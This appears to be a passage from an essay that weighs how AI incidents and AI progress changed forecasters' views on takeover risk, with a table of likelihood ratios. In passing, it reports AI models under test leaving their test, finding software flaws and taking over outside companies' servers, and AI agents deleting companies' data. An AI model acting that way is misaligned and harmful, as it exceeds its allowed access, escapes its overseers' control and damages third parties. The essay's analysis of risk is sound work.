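The ship incident gave Gebru and Bender a better example, but neither it nor AI progress seems to have changed their view. The chatbot misread the ship's cargo, so it was less capable than its users believed. The break-ins are harder for them to explain, because the model was more capable than its testers had prepared for. Unreliability can explain why it left its test, but not how it found new software flaws and took over another company's servers.

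Gary Marcus is the clearest example of a forecaster who came to expect more harm because of an incident. He had predicted a first death linked to a chatbot, and the Belgian man's suicide led him to expect many more incidents. But that forecast concerned harm to vulnerable users, so it is little evidence of whether he thinks a takeover is likely.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2025 that AI was a "normal technology" whose effects would spread over decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this leads to superintelligence. They still expect people and organisations to determine how fast AI changes society. This limited shift seems to owe more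 to AI progress than to any accident.

### Does every event confirm every view?

People on each side often accuse the other, with some justification, of treating every event as proof of its own view. In autumn 2026, Häggström used an attack by AI agents to illustrate a takeover, while Gebru and Bender used a chatbot's mistake to argue that talk of takeovers was a distraction.

Two people who disagree about AI risk can both say, without twisting the evidence, that an event fits their view. If a worried researcher and a critic each thought there was a 90% chance that a chatbot would encourage a suicidal user, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the event should not move either of them towards the other's view. Many of the incidents since 2022 are of this kind.

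| Event | More worried side | Less worried side | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots encourage suicidal users | Expected | Expected | Neither |
| AI agents delete companies' data | Expected | Expected | Neither |
| A chatbot misidentifies a ship's cargo | Unsurprising | Expected | Neither, or slightly the less worried |
| AI reaches Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% (experts in 2022) | 2.3% (superforecasters in 2022) | The more worried, by 3.7 to 1 |
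| Models under test break into outside companies | Many expected something similar | Few expected it | The more worried |
| No malfunction kills 100 people or costs $1 billion between November 2025 and December 2026 | 76% (implied by an 80% forecast) | 96% (implied by a 20% forecast) | The less worried, by 1.3 to 1 |

The accusation is fair when somebody would have drawn the same conclusion whatever happened. A person who becomes more worried after a break-in should become less worried after a long period without one. Otherwise, they are counting only the evidence that supports their view. Participants in the adversarial collaboration passed this test. The worried group said they would be less worried if testers found no dangerous abilities by 2030, and the sceptics said that demonstrations of such abilities would make them more worried.

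Yudkowsky and Soares are more open to the accusation. They write that AI might show no clearly alarming behaviour while it is still too weak to be dangerous, so years without incidents would hardly reassure them. Their position is coherent, but it means the incidents they list can't add much to their case either. They can fairly use those incidents to persuade people who had expected AI to behave well. Gebru and Bender have the opposite problem, since they have not said what an AI would have to do for them to take the possibility of a takeover seriously.

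The Forecasting Research Institute could separate the effect of incidents from the effect of AI progress, because it designed its panel to be surveyed over three years. Its questions about catastrophe closed on 10 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face and five months before METR's assessment. Asking them again between the attack and the assessment would have shown how much the break-ins alone had changed the panel's estimates, but the Institute had planned to make its next survey about the benefits of AI.
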